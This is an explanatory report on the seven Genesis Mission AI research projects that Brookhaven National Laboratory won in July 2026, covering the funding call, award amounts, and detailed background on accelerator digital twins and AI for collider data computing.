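# Brookhaven National Laboratory's Genesis Mission AI research awards of July 2026

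## What Brookhaven was awarded, and under what terms

On 22 July 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) selected seven artificial intelligence (AI) research projects that Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, New York, will lead. The projects are part of the Genesis Mission, a federal program that aims to speed up scientific research by building AI into it. Each project has nine months and a budget of between $500,000 and $750,000 to test whether AI makes a measurable difference to one kind of research. The subjects range from how particle accelerators are run to how rain forms.

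### The laboratory and the program

DOE owns Brookhaven, and a partnership between Stony Brook University and the Battelle Memorial Institute runs it, according to the Newsday article *Brookhaven National Lab awarded nearly $5M in federal funds for AI research* (Ocasio, 2026). The laboratory's best-known machines are accelerators. The National Synchrotron Light Source II (NSLS-II) produces intense X-rays for studying materials and biological samples. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was built to collide atomic nuclei and polarized protons, whose spins mostly point the same way. To replace it, Brookhaven is building the Electron-Ion Collider (EIC), which will collide electrons with protons and heavier nuclei.

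President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. DOE leads it, and Darío Gil, the department's Under Secretary for Science, directs it. *The Genesis Mission*, an August 2026 flyer from the DOE Office of Science, gives the goal as "doubling research productivity within a decade". DOE has also drawn up 26 national science and technology challenges for the program, on subjects such as microelectronics, particle accelerators, water supply and the electric grid.

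Much of the early money went into shared computing. The Department of Energy (DOE) is assembling the American Science and Security Platform, which will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets, according to the program's home page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025). Its parts include the American Science Cloud, where researchers can store, share and analyze data, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which prepares scientific data and builds AI models from them. In December 2025 DOE announced $320 million in awards for this stage of the work. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) lists ModCon, 14 projects in robotics and automated laboratories, and 37 awards for preparing data and developing models. Brookhaven takes part in both the cloud and the consortium, so it was already involved in the program before it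 won any of the July projects.

### The call for applications

The seven projects come from a single Department of Energy (DOE) funding call, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), which DOE issued on 17 March as Request for Application (RFA) DE-FOA-0003612. Applications for the smaller awards were due six weeks later, on 28 April. DOE expected to spend $293.76 million under the RFA, using that year's appropriations and earlier ones.

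The RFA has 21 topics. Seventeen come from the national challenges, and the other four concern needs of the whole program, such as scientific software and cybersecurity. DOE listed several narrow focus areas under each topic, and an application for one of the smaller awards had to address exactly one of them.

Those smaller awards make up Phase I. A small team spends nine months designing a research workflow that includes AI, demonstrating it, and measuring whether it brings an "AI advantage", the RFA's term for a measurable gain in research from using AI. A team may show that its predictions have improved, that its experiments run faster, or how performance rises with more data or computing power. It may also propose its own metric. DOE wants the final results to be quantitative and to help it judge whether a larger investment would be worth making.

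Phase II awards are larger and fund three years of work by a bigger team. Their size caused some confusion at first because, in most places, the March text put them at three to five times the Phase I award, which read literally is $1.5 million to $3.75 million. On 10 April DOE amended the RFA to add "per year" throughout, and the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) sets out the resulting amounts. A $500,000 award for nine months is a rate of about $667,000 a year, and three times that rate is $2 million a year, or $6 million over three years. A $750,000 award is a rate of $1 million a year, and five times that rate is $5 million a year, or $15 million over three years. Only a small fraction of Phase I teams will receive Phase II awards, and each must first pass a go/no-go review six months or more into its work.

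No laboratory could apply alone. DOE sorted eligible institutions into three categories:

- DOE's national laboratories and scientific user facilities
- industry
- universities, nonprofits and others

Every Phase I team needed members from at least two categories of institution. The lead institution counts, so Brookhaven filled the laboratory category and had to find at least one company, university or nonprofit for each project. A partner need not receive any DOE money, but it must contribute ideas to the research, so a company that only lent its name would not satisfy the rule. The cloud project exceeds the minimum, with three universities (Michigan Technological University, Columbia University and Stony Brook University) and one company, Quantum Computing, Inc.

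An institution could lead only one application per focus area across both phases, and a scientist could lead only one application as principal investigator. Brookhaven's seven awards therefore have seven different leaders and, if DOE enforced its rule, cover seven different focus areas.

The awards also require teams to use the shared platform where practical, and to put their data and models on it in a form that other authorized researchers can find and reuse. Teams must work on problems whose results they can publish openly. In return, DOE promised them access to AI models and software from industry partners, tools for building AI agents (systems that choose their own actions to carry out a task in several steps), and high-performance computers. That access could be worth a good deal to a project of this size, because half a million dollars pays for a few people for nine months and would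 not go far toward training a large model on rented machines.

### The July selections

The Department of Energy (DOE) announced 278 selections at a summit in Washington on 22 July. It called the response to its request for applications the largest to any funding opportunity in its history. National laboratories lead 87 of the projects, universities 168, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Brookhaven leads seven of the 87 laboratory projects and is a partner in about thirty projects led by other institutions.

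Nearly all the July selections were small. *Science* reported that all but one of the winners would receive Phase I funding, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). The exception appears to be Prometheus, a nuclear energy project at Idaho National Laboratory, which Penn State, one of its partners, describes as the first Phase II award. DOE put its largest July selection, a three-year nuclear energy project, at $60 million, four times the top of the usual Phase II range. The other 277 projects would together cost between $138.5 million and $207.75 million at Phase I rates. Adding that $60 million brings the July total to between $199 million and $268 million, within the $293.76 million DOE had set aside.

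### The seven projects

DOE has published very little about any single project. The list of selections that the Department of Energy (2026) posted that day gives each project's investigator, title and institution, but no sums or focus areas. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*, a trade news report, noted how little else the department had released. Brookhaven National Laboratory's own announcement, *Brookhaven Lab Awarded 7 Genesis Mission Projects*, adds a sentence or two on each of the laboratory's projects. Anyone who wants to know how a project will work has to turn to its investigators' earlier papers, and a nine-month plan may well differ from what those papers suggest.

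The headline, opening sentence and list in Brookhaven's announcement all give the number of projects as seven, but one sentence mistakenly gives it as five. Brookhaven National Laboratory's later *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) also has seven and names the principal investigators. The table shortens three of the longest project titles.

| Project | Principal investigator | Field | Facility or equipment in Brookhaven's description | Likely focus area in the RFA |
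|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Driven, Self-Learning Digital Twins for Robust Operation of Particle Accelerators | Kevin Brown | Accelerator physics | Particle accelerators, none by name | 13-A, AI-driven Accelerator Facilities |
| AI-Based Computing and AI-Ready Data for Collider Experiments | Alexei Klimentov | Nuclear and high energy physics computing | Electron-Ion Collider and Large Hadron Collider | 14-C, Expedited Discovery from High Complexity and Petabyte-Scale Datasets (possibly 14-A) |
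| From Materials to Circuits: An AI-Native EDA Framework | Soumayajit Mandal | Microelectronics | Chips for particle detectors, quantum sensors and fusion diagnostics | 9-E, Physics-Based Circuit Design, Simulation, and Emulation |
| Deployable Cavity Coupled Cold Atom Quantum Sensing Platform Driven by Agentic AI | Gabriella Carini | Quantum sensing | Sensors for high energy physics experiments | 8-C, AI for Quantum Imaging and Sensing (possibly 8-B) |
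| An Automated, Multimodal-AI-Enabled Cloud Chamber | Arthur Sedlacek | Atmospheric science | A cloud chamber | 15-A, Cloud Microphysics and Atmospheric Turbulence (confirmed by DOE) |
| MARS: scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement learning for Scientific hypothesis generation | Yihui Ren | Computational science | None | 19-B, Hypothesis Generation from Multi-Modal Data |
| Cross-Domain Scientific Reasoning through Composable Foundation Models | David Park | Computational science | AI models from across the Genesis Mission | 19-C, Composable and Modular Foundation Models |

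Some of the titles use technical terms. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine that updates with data from that machine. EDA, or electronic design automation, is software for designing chips. In atmospheric science, a cloud chamber is a vessel in which researchers make small clouds under controlled conditions. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by rewarding it for good results. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, and "composable" foundation models can be joined together.

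The last column of the table is mostly inference. DOE confirmed the focus area only for the cloud project, which its August flyer lists under "Cloud Microphysics and Atmospheric Turbulence." The other six are based on comparing each project's wording with the RFA's, and some match more closely than others. Ren's title shares the phrase "hypothesis generation" with focus area 19-B, and Park's shares "composable" and "foundation models" with 19-C. DOE asked for digital twins of particle accelerators in 13-A, and Brown's team proposes to build them. Mandal's project fits well in 9-E, where DOE asked for AI that links the composition of materials to circuit performance and mentioned electronic design automation.

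Carini's and Klimentov's projects are harder to assign to a focus area. Carini's sensor uses atoms, which points to 8-C, but Brookhaven's description emphasizes tuning and stabilizing it in real time, and 8-B covers real-time tuning. Klimentov's project deals with the growing volume of collider data, which suggests 14-C. But its title includes "AI-ready data", and in 14-A DOE sought data for training foundation models and named the Electron-Ion Collider as a possible source. The limit of one application per focus area does not help here, because Brookhaven has no other award under topic 8 or topic 14. It does support putting Ren's and Park's projects in different focus areas, since both fall under the same topic.

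DOE's Office of Science, which funds basic research, supports all seven. Several also continue work already under way at the laboratory. Brookhaven's web page *Artificial Intelligence* describes a "science exocortex", a set of cooperating AI agents that search the literature, propose hypotheses and analyze data, which sounds much like the setting for Ren's project. The page also covers digital twins, custom chips with AI built into them, and AI models trained on accelerator data. The laboratory says that AI agents at NSLS-II already routinely decide which measurement to make next. The page is promotional and gives little evidence, so it is a better guide to what Brookhaven has been working on than to how well the work has gone.

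### How much money

If DOE keeps to its range of $500,000 to $750,000 per award, the seven awards will total between $3.5 million and $5.25 million.

The figure of "nearly $5 million" comes from Hendrik Hamann, Brookhaven's chief AI scientist for Innovation, Science, and Security, who told Newsday in the week after the announcement that the total could approach that amount. A laboratory spokesperson told Ocasio that negotiations with DOE would settle the actual value. The headline's "awarded nearly $5M" is therefore firmer than anything Hamann is reported to have said. A total of $5 million would average about $714,000 per project, so he evidently expected most of the seven to receive amounts near the top of the range.

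It is less clear how much of this money Brookhaven would receive. In its answers to applicants, the Department of Energy (DOE) applied the range of $500,000 to $750,000 to a whole project, and every project has partners. DOE prefers each institution on a team to file its own budget and receive its own funding, and it expected companies to take up to a fifth of the money. If Hamann was adding up whole projects, Brookhaven's share will be less than $5 million, perhaps much less.

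A larger award shows how much a project's total funding can exceed the laboratory's share. On 1 September DOE announced a separate Phase II project, led by Hamann, to build a foundation model of the electric grid. Of its $14.2 million over three years, $3.9 million, or a little over a quarter, goes to the laboratory, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* (2026). The grid project has many more partners than a Phase I team would, so the laboratory's share of the seven Phase I awards may differ. The grid money comes through DOE's Office of Electricity and is not part of the "nearly $5 million".

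None of the money was certain in July. DOE warned in its announcement that selection "is not a commitment by DOE to issue an award or provide funding", and reserved the right to end negotiations and withdraw a selection for any reason. The warning is standard and also appeared in the August flyer, and nothing suggests that DOE has withdrawn any of Brookhaven's seven projects. In its September announcement about the grid, Brookhaven wrote that DOE had "awarded" the seven projects in July, but gave no amounts. Its project list, updated on 8 October, has none either. Hamann's estimate therefore remains the best public figure for the total.

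DOE told applicants to budget for a single nine-month period, from 1 July 2026 to 31 March 2027. It announced the selections three weeks after that period was due to begin, with negotiations still to follow, so a project that gets its full nine months will probably run past March.

Press coverage has also reported several other sums that are easy to confuse with Brookhaven's. Ocasio reports that Stony Brook University separately won $1.6 million from the Genesis Mission. The university helps run the laboratory, and Hamann holds a joint appointment there, but the money is for Stony Brook's own projects. DOE lists at least three of these, which would cost $1.5 million or more at Phase I rates, so the figure is plausible.

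The same article cites the White House for "over $5 billion" in federal funds for the national effort. That figure covers the whole program and is about a thousand times Brookhaven's. It may also include non-federal money. AAU attributes it to a 22 July release from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and refers only to "commitments", and DOE announced more than $800 million in commitments from the program's partners the same day.

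On 8 October, DOE announced 12 more Phase II awards, worth $159 million, and six more Phase I projects, bringing the first year's total to 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Brookhaven updated its list of Phase I projects the same day, adding one in which it is a partner. The number it leads stayed at seven.

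## Self-learning digital twins for particle accelerators

Kevin Brown works in Brookhaven's Collider-Accelerator Department, which ran RHIC. According to the laboratory, his project will build models of particle accelerators that predict a machine's condition and learn from its live data, to make operations more reliable. The best guide to what the project may do is a paper that Brown and four colleagues published in August 2026 on a digital twin of the Booster, one of the laboratory's accelerators.

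### How a beam reaches the collider

Brookhaven accelerates particles in stages. Polarized protons begin in an ion source that uses laser light to line up their spins, and a linear accelerator takes them to 200 million electronvolts. A ring called the Booster then raises them to 1.5 billion electronvolts, and a larger ring, the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), accelerates them further before they enter the collider. Heavy ions such as gold can start in a different source, the Electron Beam Ion Source (EBIS), and join the same route at the Booster.

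Dipole magnets bend the beam, quadrupole magnets focus it and small corrector magnets steer it. Radio-frequency cavities accelerate the particles and keep them in bunches. Mistakes early in the chain are serious because injection and early acceleration set the maximum brightness of the beam in the collider, according to the conference abstract *Improve Beam Brightness with Bayesian Optimization at the AGS Booster Injection*, which Brown co-wrote. A bright beam packs many particles into a small space.

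Operators have traditionally found good settings by trial and error. In *Application of Bayesian Optimization on Booster to AGS Injection at BNL*, Georg Hoffstaetter, a Cornell physicist who works with Brown, explains that this takes so long because the injectors handle many kinds of ion and have many controls but few instruments to show what the beam is doing. The best settings also drift, so operators have to keep searching for them. Even a small part of the chain has far too many combinations to try. The beamlines on either side of the EBIS have 19 adjustable power supplies between them, and ten possible settings for each would make 10 billion billion combinations.

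Polarized protons are harder still, because they lose polarization during acceleration. In a talk to RHIC's advisory committee, Hoffstaetter (2022) estimated that 20% is lost between the source and the experiments. The scientific value of some collisions between two polarized beams rises with the fourth power of the polarization, so he estimated that this loss cuts their value by a factor of two. By the same rule, 5% more polarization would raise their value by about a fifth. The EIC will need 70% polarization, while the AGS now delivers 65%, according to *Realizing the Scientific Program with Polarized Ion Beams at EIC* (2025).

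### The collider has closed, but its injectors remain

RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, more than five months before DOE selected Brown's project. According to Brookhaven Lab's *A Smashing Success* (2026), engineers will replace one of RHIC's two rings with an electron ring in the same tunnel. They will refurbish the other ring for ions, and the existing injectors will feed it.

The EIC is years from having a beam to tune. Site construction should start in early 2027 and finish by the mid-2030s, according to Brookhaven Lab's *Allen Weeks Named Electron-Ion Collider Project Director* (2026). The project had spent about $400 million of its $2.8 billion cost by August. That month it completed its first long-lead purchase, 1,069 lead-tungstate crystals for the detector, as Brookhaven Lab's *First Procurement Contract Complete for New EIC Detector* (2026) reports. In November,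 Brookhaven Lab's *The Electron-Ion Collider Is Driving Physics and Training Scientists* (2026) estimated that the first discoveries were about a decade away.

A nine-month project that depends on live data therefore needs another machine, most likely the injectors. The Department of Energy focus area that fits the project covers accelerators "currently operating or under construction", which would exclude RHIC. Brown's recent papers are mostly about the injectors, and the Booster also supplies heavy ions to the NASA Space Radiation Laboratory. Old data may help too, since Brookhaven plans to train AI for the EIC on RHIC's accelerator records. But a twin that learns as the machine runs needs beam time, and the award announcement does not mention any.

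### How a digital twin works

Operators can use a digital twin to predict how changing a magnet's current would affect the beam, without adjusting the accelerator itself.

*Machine learning assisted Bayesian calibration of an accelerator digital twin* (Kelly, Brown and colleagues, 2026) starts with a physics simulation of the Booster in Bmad, a program that calculates how charged particles move through magnets. The simulation's predictions were wrong by several percent. The team suspected the Booster's 48 quadrupoles, because the formula that converts their current into a magnetic field relies on measurements from 1992 and 1993 and treats the magnets as alike. They gave each quadrupole its own strength factor, where 0.98 means that the magnet is 2% weaker than the formula predicts.

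Finding the 48 factors meant comparing many thousands of combinations with measurements. The search method also required the rate at which each prediction changed with each factor, which Bmad could not supply. So the team trained a neural network to imitate Bmad, using more than 800,000 simulated examples for horizontal motion and a similar number for vertical. The network's predictions typically differed from Bmad's by 0.057 mm horizontally and 0.017 mm vertically. Both figures are well below the 0.15 mm uncertainty of the Booster's beam position monitors, so the network added little error.

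The team then calibrated the model against the real beam. A script changed one corrector magnet at a time, by 22 amperes in each direction, and recorded how far the beam moved at each monitor. A beam kicked sideways weaves around the ring in a pattern that depends on the strengths of the quadrupoles. Kelly and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate those strengths from the measurements. They started with a range of plausible values for each factor, centered on 1 with a spread of 3%, and narrowed it to the values that fitted the measurements. The width of the remaining range is the uncertainty estimate.

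Most of the quadrupoles came out within 2.5% of their expected strength. One, D8, had a factor of 0.958, with a 95% range of about ±0.02. Its factor stayed low however the team selected the data, and they do not yet know why. When they put the new factors into Bmad, the model's horizontal errors fell by half and its vertical errors by less. They measured this improvement on the same data they used to find the factors, so it is weak evidence of how well the twin would predict the beam on another day.

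The last step is to recommend a setting, which Kelly and colleagues did not do. In principle, this is simple. The software tries many settings on the fast network, rejects any whose outcome is too uncertain, and offers the operator the best of the rest.

### Correcting one magnet

This example, with invented numbers, shows how a measurement corrects a prediction. A simulation predicts that a 22-ampere current in a steering magnet will move the beam by 5.00 mm at a downstream monitor. The magnet's strength factor is uncertain by 3%, so the prediction is uncertain by 0.15 mm.

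The operator applies the current, and the monitor reads 4.70 mm. Taken alone, that reading would imply a strength factor of 0.94. The reading and the prediction are both uncertain by 0.15 mm, so the twin gives them equal weight and sets the factor halfway between the two values they imply, at 0.97. Because this new estimate combines the prediction and a reading, the twin gives it twice the weight of the next reading. If the next reading is also 4.70 mm, the factor falls to 0.96.

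| Readings of 4.70 mm so far | Estimated strength factor | Predicted movement at 22 amperes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 ± 0.030 | 5.00 ± 0.15 mm |
| 1 | 0.970 ± 0.021 | 4.85 ± 0.11 mm |
| 2 | 0.960 ± 0.017 | 4.80 ± 0.09 mm |
| 8 | 0.947 ± 0.010 | 4.73 ± 0.05 mm |

Suppose the operator wants to move the beam by 5.00 mm. The original simulation would have recommended 22 amperes, but after eight readings, the twin recommends a little over 23.

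The Booster is much harder because all 48 of its factors are unknown at once. Kelly and colleagues found that the estimates for neighboring quadrupoles were strongly linked, since a slightly stronger magnet can partly mask the effect of a weaker one nearby.

### Drift and faulty sensors

The example assumes that the magnet's strength stays constant. Real machines drift as temperatures and power supply outputs change, and a twin that has already gathered a lot of data adjusts slowly. If the magnet's true strength factor changed to 1.00 after the eighth reading, a ninth reading of 5.00 mm would raise the estimate only from 0.947 to 0.952. The usual remedy is to give readings less weight as they age. Choosing how much less takes judgment, because if the twin discounts old readings too quickly, its estimates will follow random noise.

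A faulty sensor is a worse problem. If the steering magnet were perfect and the monitor read 6% low, the numbers in the table would be exactly the same, so that monitor's data alone could not reveal the error. The twin would assign more certainty to its wrong estimate of the magnet's strength with every reading, and an operator who followed its advice would move the beam by about 5.3 mm instead of 5.00 mm.

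Other monitors could help distinguish a weak magnet from a bad monitor, because a weak magnet changes the readings all round the ring and a bad monitor changes only its own. But the Booster has few monitors to spare. It was designed for 24 in each direction, but hardware failures and lack of room left Kelly and colleagues with 15 horizontal and 18 vertical ones. Three monitors produced outlying readings, and one of these had a known hardware fault. The team found the affected measurements by hand and removed 24 of them. Even then, the twin's stated uncertainties were too small at two other monitors.

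A twin that updates itself during operations would have to do this checking automatically and learn from less informative data. Kelly and colleagues got their most precise estimates by kicking the beam as far as they could in one direction and then the other, which operators would not want to do while delivering beam to an experiment. They trained their neural network only on strength factors between 0.94 and 1.06, so a magnet that drifted outside that range would require new simulations and more training. The team calibrated the model in the 2026 paper once, from stored data. Making calibration continuous and safe is probably the main new work in Brown's project.

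### Results from the real machines

Brookhaven's researchers have also used machine learning to tune accelerators without a full digital twin. Their usual method is Bayesian optimization. The software tries a few settings and fits a statistical model to the results, then uses the model to predict the outcome of every untried setting and the uncertainty of each prediction. It tries the most promising setting, adds the result to the model and repeats. This suits accelerators because each trial is slow and the measurements are noisy.

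The clearest published numbers come from work that did not involve Brown. In 2023, Gu, Coe and colleagues tuned the EBIS beamlines with a beam of silicon ions, as described in *Bayesian Optimization of The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider Luminosity via $s^*$ Control* (2026). Each trial took about 46 seconds. They spent 70 trials on the ten power supplies of the line that carries ions out of the source, then 60 on the nine of the line that carries ions in. Together, the new settings raised the beam's intensity by about 70%. Tuning all 19 supplies at once for another 90 trials added 7%.

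The 70% gain is relative to the default settings. Gu and colleagues write that an experienced operator can reach the same intensity in one to two weeks. The software was faster, needing a few hours for each stage.

The results on RHIC itself were much weaker. In October and November 2025, Gu and colleagues tried to increase the collision rate by moving the point where one of the beams is narrowest. When they started from settings that were deliberately half a meter off in each direction, the software recovered the lost collisions. Its best result from the normal settings was a gain of 0.036 kHz, too small to detect in a signal with a noise level of 0.078 kHz.

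The team had a good explanation for this result. The detector they had meant to use records only collisions within 10 cm of the center, but its signal reached the control room several minutes late. They instead used one that counts collisions along the whole length of the bunches, which are about a meter long, so its signal barely changes when the beams' narrowest point moves. The signal also fell steadily as the beams degraded, so the team kept returning to the normal settings to check whether a drop came from a bad setting or from the beams themselves. The same adjustment should matter far more at the EIC, where the proton bunches will be only 6 to 7.5 cm long.

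Brown and his colleagues have worked on the stages in between. The abstract on Booster injection reports experiments in which Bayesian optimization adjusted the magnets between the linear accelerator and the Booster, and concludes that the method can improve injection. *Application of Bayesian optimization to BtA injection at BNL* (2025) covers the next transfer, from the Booster to the AGS, where the software used up to four steering magnets and a few quadrupoles. The talk *Use of AI/ML for higher brightness and higher polarization of hadron beams* (2025) describes the injection tuning as comparable to that of expert operators but faster, which agrees with what Gu and colleagues found at the EBIS.

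Another group that includes Brown has used reinforcement learning to merge small bunches of particles into larger ones. The software adjusts the radio-frequency system so that the particles spread out as little as possible as the bunches merge. Gao, Sukhanov and colleagues report tests on the real machine. According to the 2025 talk, the trained software can now find suitable voltages in a single attempt, though it is unclear from the abstract whether it did so on the accelerator or in simulation. The researchers have since begun training similar software to keep the transfer from the Booster to the AGS steady as conditions drift, which is close to the aim of Brown's new project.

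Proton polarization was the original reason for much of this work. A two-year, $1.5 million DOE grant that began in September 2023 paid for research on raising it with Bayesian methods. Hoffstaetter (2023) said the team would try to make the beam more compact, time some of the equipment more accurately, and weaken the resonances that disturb the protons' spins. The 2025 talk has "higher polarization" in its title. Its abstract reports progress in tuning and in modeling the magnets, which ought to help, but gives no measured increase in polarization.

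Simulation played a secondary role in most of this work. The Booster twin's neural network learned entirely from simulated beams, but the strength factors came from real measurements. The EBIS and RHIC results all came from real beams. The Booster twin contains a good deal of physics but doesn't recommend settings, while the software that tuned the EBIS recommended settings without a physics model. None of these experiments combined the two approaches. Gu and colleagues suggest building known physics into future versions of their optimizer. The kind of twin described in the focus area, which would advise operators, would similarly combine the approaches by adding recommendations to a physics model.

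### The larger accelerator project at Berkeley

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads a much larger project related to Brown's, the Multi-Office Accelerator Team Core (MOAT-Core), which won Phase II funding in October 2026. It will develop a shared AI platform for designing accelerators and running them autonomously, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). DOE gave no funding figure for MOAT-Core alone, but that month's 12 Phase II awards average just over $13 million, roughly 20 times the budget of a Phase I project.

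MOAT-Core grew out of an earlier Genesis Mission project, MOAT, which brings together seven national laboratories. Berkeley Lab's *Harnessing AI for Particle Accelerator Innovation* lists Brookhaven as a member. The team's best-known product is Osprey, a system of AI agents that gives operators quicker access to an accelerator's controls and data. The Department of Energy says eight facilities have installed it. Fermilab, another member, reported in spring 2026 that Osprey made specific tasks 100 times faster, but described the team's AI systems as still in early development.

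The two projects could be combined, although their published descriptions do not mention this. An agent that can change a magnet's current should have a reliable forecast of the effect, and a well-calibrated twin could provide one. Among the Phase I awards, Brown's team has a close counterpart at Michigan State University's Facility for Rare Isotope Beams, which is working with Argonne National Laboratory on digital twins for heavy-ion accelerators and isotope separators, as FRIB (2026) announced the day after the July selections.

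## AI in the computing systems behind collider experiments

After the beams collide, a worldwide network of computers stores the detector's data and turns them into measurements. Alexei Klimentov's project would build AI into the computing systems of the EIC and of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory, the project should help the laboratories handle growing volumes of data, reduce operators' workload and speed up discoveries.

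Neither focus area that might cover the project mentions running computing systems. In 14-C, the closer match, the Department of Energy asked for AI that can draw scientific insight from petabyte-scale datasets and "automate big-data analysis". Klimentov's team may therefore have to show that running the computers better speeds up physics research as well as shortening queues.

### From the detector to a published result

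At ATLAS, one of the LHC's main experiments, electronics record the signals that particles leave in the detector. A fast filter called the trigger discards most collisions, and CERN stores the rest. Reconstruction software then calculates the particles' paths and energies from the signals. Researchers also simulate collisions and reconstruct them in the same way to compare a theory's predictions with the detector's data. Central teams reduce the real and simulated collisions to smaller datasets for particular kinds of study. Physicists analyze these, estimate the uncertainties and publish the results.

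*Data Management System Analysis for Distributed Computing Workloads* (Hsu, Korchuganova and colleagues, 2025) explains that about 200 computing centers in more than 40 countries share this work. CERN, the Tier-0 center, records the raw data and processes them first. Tier-1 centers, mostly large national laboratories, keep long-term copies and reprocess the data when the software or calibrations improve. Tier-2 centers, typically at universities, run simulations and physicists' analyses, and small Tier-3 centers serve local researchers.

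Brookhaven runs a Tier-1 center. It was among the busiest sites, both in jobs and in data volume, in the five months of records examined in *Towards an Introspective Dynamic Model of Globally Distributed Computing Infrastructures* (Kilic, Park and colleagues, 2025). Between May and July 2025, a Tier-1 center in New York, evidently Brookhaven's, moved 32.2 petabytes (32.2 million gigabytes) within its own systems.

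Two programs coordinate the network. Rucio tracks the data and copies them between sites. By mid-2024 it managed about 1,000 PB for ATLAS, more than twice as much as in 2018. The Production and Distributed Analysis system (PanDA), which Brookhaven researchers help develop, assigns each job to a site. It handles roughly a million jobs a day on about a million processor cores, according to *Operational Experience and R&D results using the Google Cloud* (2024). *Integrating the PanDA Workload Management System with the Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (2023) reports about 300 million jobs a year, or 820,000 a day, from more than 1,500 users.

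When a physicist submits a task, PanDA splits it into jobs that each process some of the files. It picks a site for each job based on the job's type and priority, the location of its data and the state of the site. Its basic rule is to send the job to a site that already holds the data. If the chosen site doesn't have the data, Rucio sends a copy there. This rule keeps most traffic local. ATLAS moved 958 PB in those three months of 2025, of which 738 PB stayed within a single site.

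### What the EIC's detector will need

The EIC's detector, ePIC, will stream data continuously instead of relying on a trigger to pick out collisions. Its computing plan has four levels, called Echelons. Echelon 0 is at the detector. Brookhaven and the Jefferson Lab in Virginia share Echelon 1, and each will keep a full copy of the data. Other laboratories and universities make up the remaining levels. *ePIC Streaming Computing Model and E0-E1 Data Flow* (Diefenthaler, 2026) reports that the plan passed reviews between 2023 and 2025.

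Diefenthaler (2024) calculated that a year's running at an average of 30 gigabits per second would produce 35.5 PB, or 71 PB for the two copies. In a later talk, Diefenthaler (2026) gave a rate of up to 100 gigabits per second. Wenaus (2025), a Brookhaven physicist, put ePIC's storage needs at about 400 PB a year around 2034, more than ATLAS now accumulates. That figure presumably includes reconstructed and simulated data. Processing one year's data would take about a million core-years, according to Diefenthaler (2025), enough to keep every core ATLAS now uses busy for a year.

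Timing matters more for ePIC than for ATLAS. The ePIC Streaming Computing Model Working Group (2025) plans a buffer at Echelon 0 that can hold 72 hours of data, about 1 PB at the average rate. Buffers at the two laboratories would hold three weeks of data, which leaves time for a calibration of about two weeks. Full reconstruction can wait for that calibration. Monitoring has the strictest time limit, according to *ePIC Latency Requirements for Data Transfer and Processing* (2025), because physicists watching for detector faults need results quickly. A scheduler would have to put monitoring first without letting the buffers fill up.

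PanDA may do this job too. Brookhaven has built a testbed that uses PanDA and Rucio to simulate the flow of data from Echelon 0 to Echelon 1, though ePIC was still evaluating PanDA in October 2025 (Nilsson, Maeno and Wenaus, 2025, *MCP Agents in PanDA*). The EIC will not produce collisions for years, so only the LHC can provide a real workload for Klimentov's team during its nine-month project.

### Choosing between two sites

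An example with mostly invented numbers shows what a better scheduler would have to work out. A job reads 216 gigabytes of data and runs for four hours. Site A holds the data but has a six-hour queue. Site B has a one-hour queue but must first receive a copy of the data. Jobs fail 5% of the time at A and 20% at B, and a failed job must start over. The expected time to a successful result is the length of one attempt divided by the probability of success.

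The network speeds are realistic. Hsu and colleagues measured a connection between two sites that at first ran mostly below 10 megabytes per second and later exceeded 60.

| | Site A | Site B at 60 MB/s | Site B at 10 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0 hours | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Queue | 6 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Run time | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| One attempt | 10 hours | 6 hours | 11 hours |
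| Risk of failure | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected time to success | 10.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 13.8 hours |

PanDA's basic rule favors A. B is three hours better when the connection is fast, even though its jobs fail four times as often, but A is better by about the same margin when the connection is slow. The right choice depends on network speed over the next few hours, which a trained model might be able to forecast.

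B is faster, but it loses an average of one hour of computing to failed attempts for each success, compared with about 13 minutes for A. If the scheduler sends every such job to B, the queue there will grow until B is no longer faster.

Something similar happens on the real network. Hsu and colleagues looked at jobs that had spent at least a tenth of their wait on file transfers. The worst delays were much longer for jobs at sites that already held the data than for jobs whose data came from elsewhere.

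### Forecasting what a job will need

REDWOOD (Resilient Federated Workflows in a Heterogeneous Computing Environment), a DOE-funded project that runs from 2023 to 2028, provides the most direct test of AI in PanDA. Klimentov works on it with Yihui Ren and David Park, who lead two of Brookhaven's other Genesis Mission projects.

PanDA has no advance information on how much memory or time a job will need, so it runs a few "scout jobs" from each task and measures them before releasing the rest. This takes about seven hours on average, but a few thousand of the hundreds of thousands of scout jobs have taken more than 150 hours.

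*Machine Learning-Driven Predictive Resource Management in Complex Science Workflows* (Chowdhury, Maeno and colleagues, 2025) describes four neural networks designed to replace the scouts and trained on records of 4 million successful tasks. The networks use only information available to PanDA when a task arrives, such as the type of processing, the software and the number of files. Each predicts a category, such as one of four levels of memory, instead of an exact figure. The team tested them on records held back from training, then on about 100,000 tasks in a test system that closely imitates ATLAS production.

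| Forecast | Categories | Accuracy on held-back records | Accuracy in the test system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per core | 4 | 88% | 80.5% |
| Processor time | 5 | 86% | 85.8% |
| Rate of reading and writing data | 2 | 94% | 93.9% |
| Run time | 5 | 91% | 83.9% |

The forecasts take less than a second. All four forecasts were right for 57.4% of tasks, and at least three were right for 89.1%. If the networks made their mistakes independently, all four would be right about 54% of the time, so the errors are spread over many tasks rather than concentrated in a few difficult ones.

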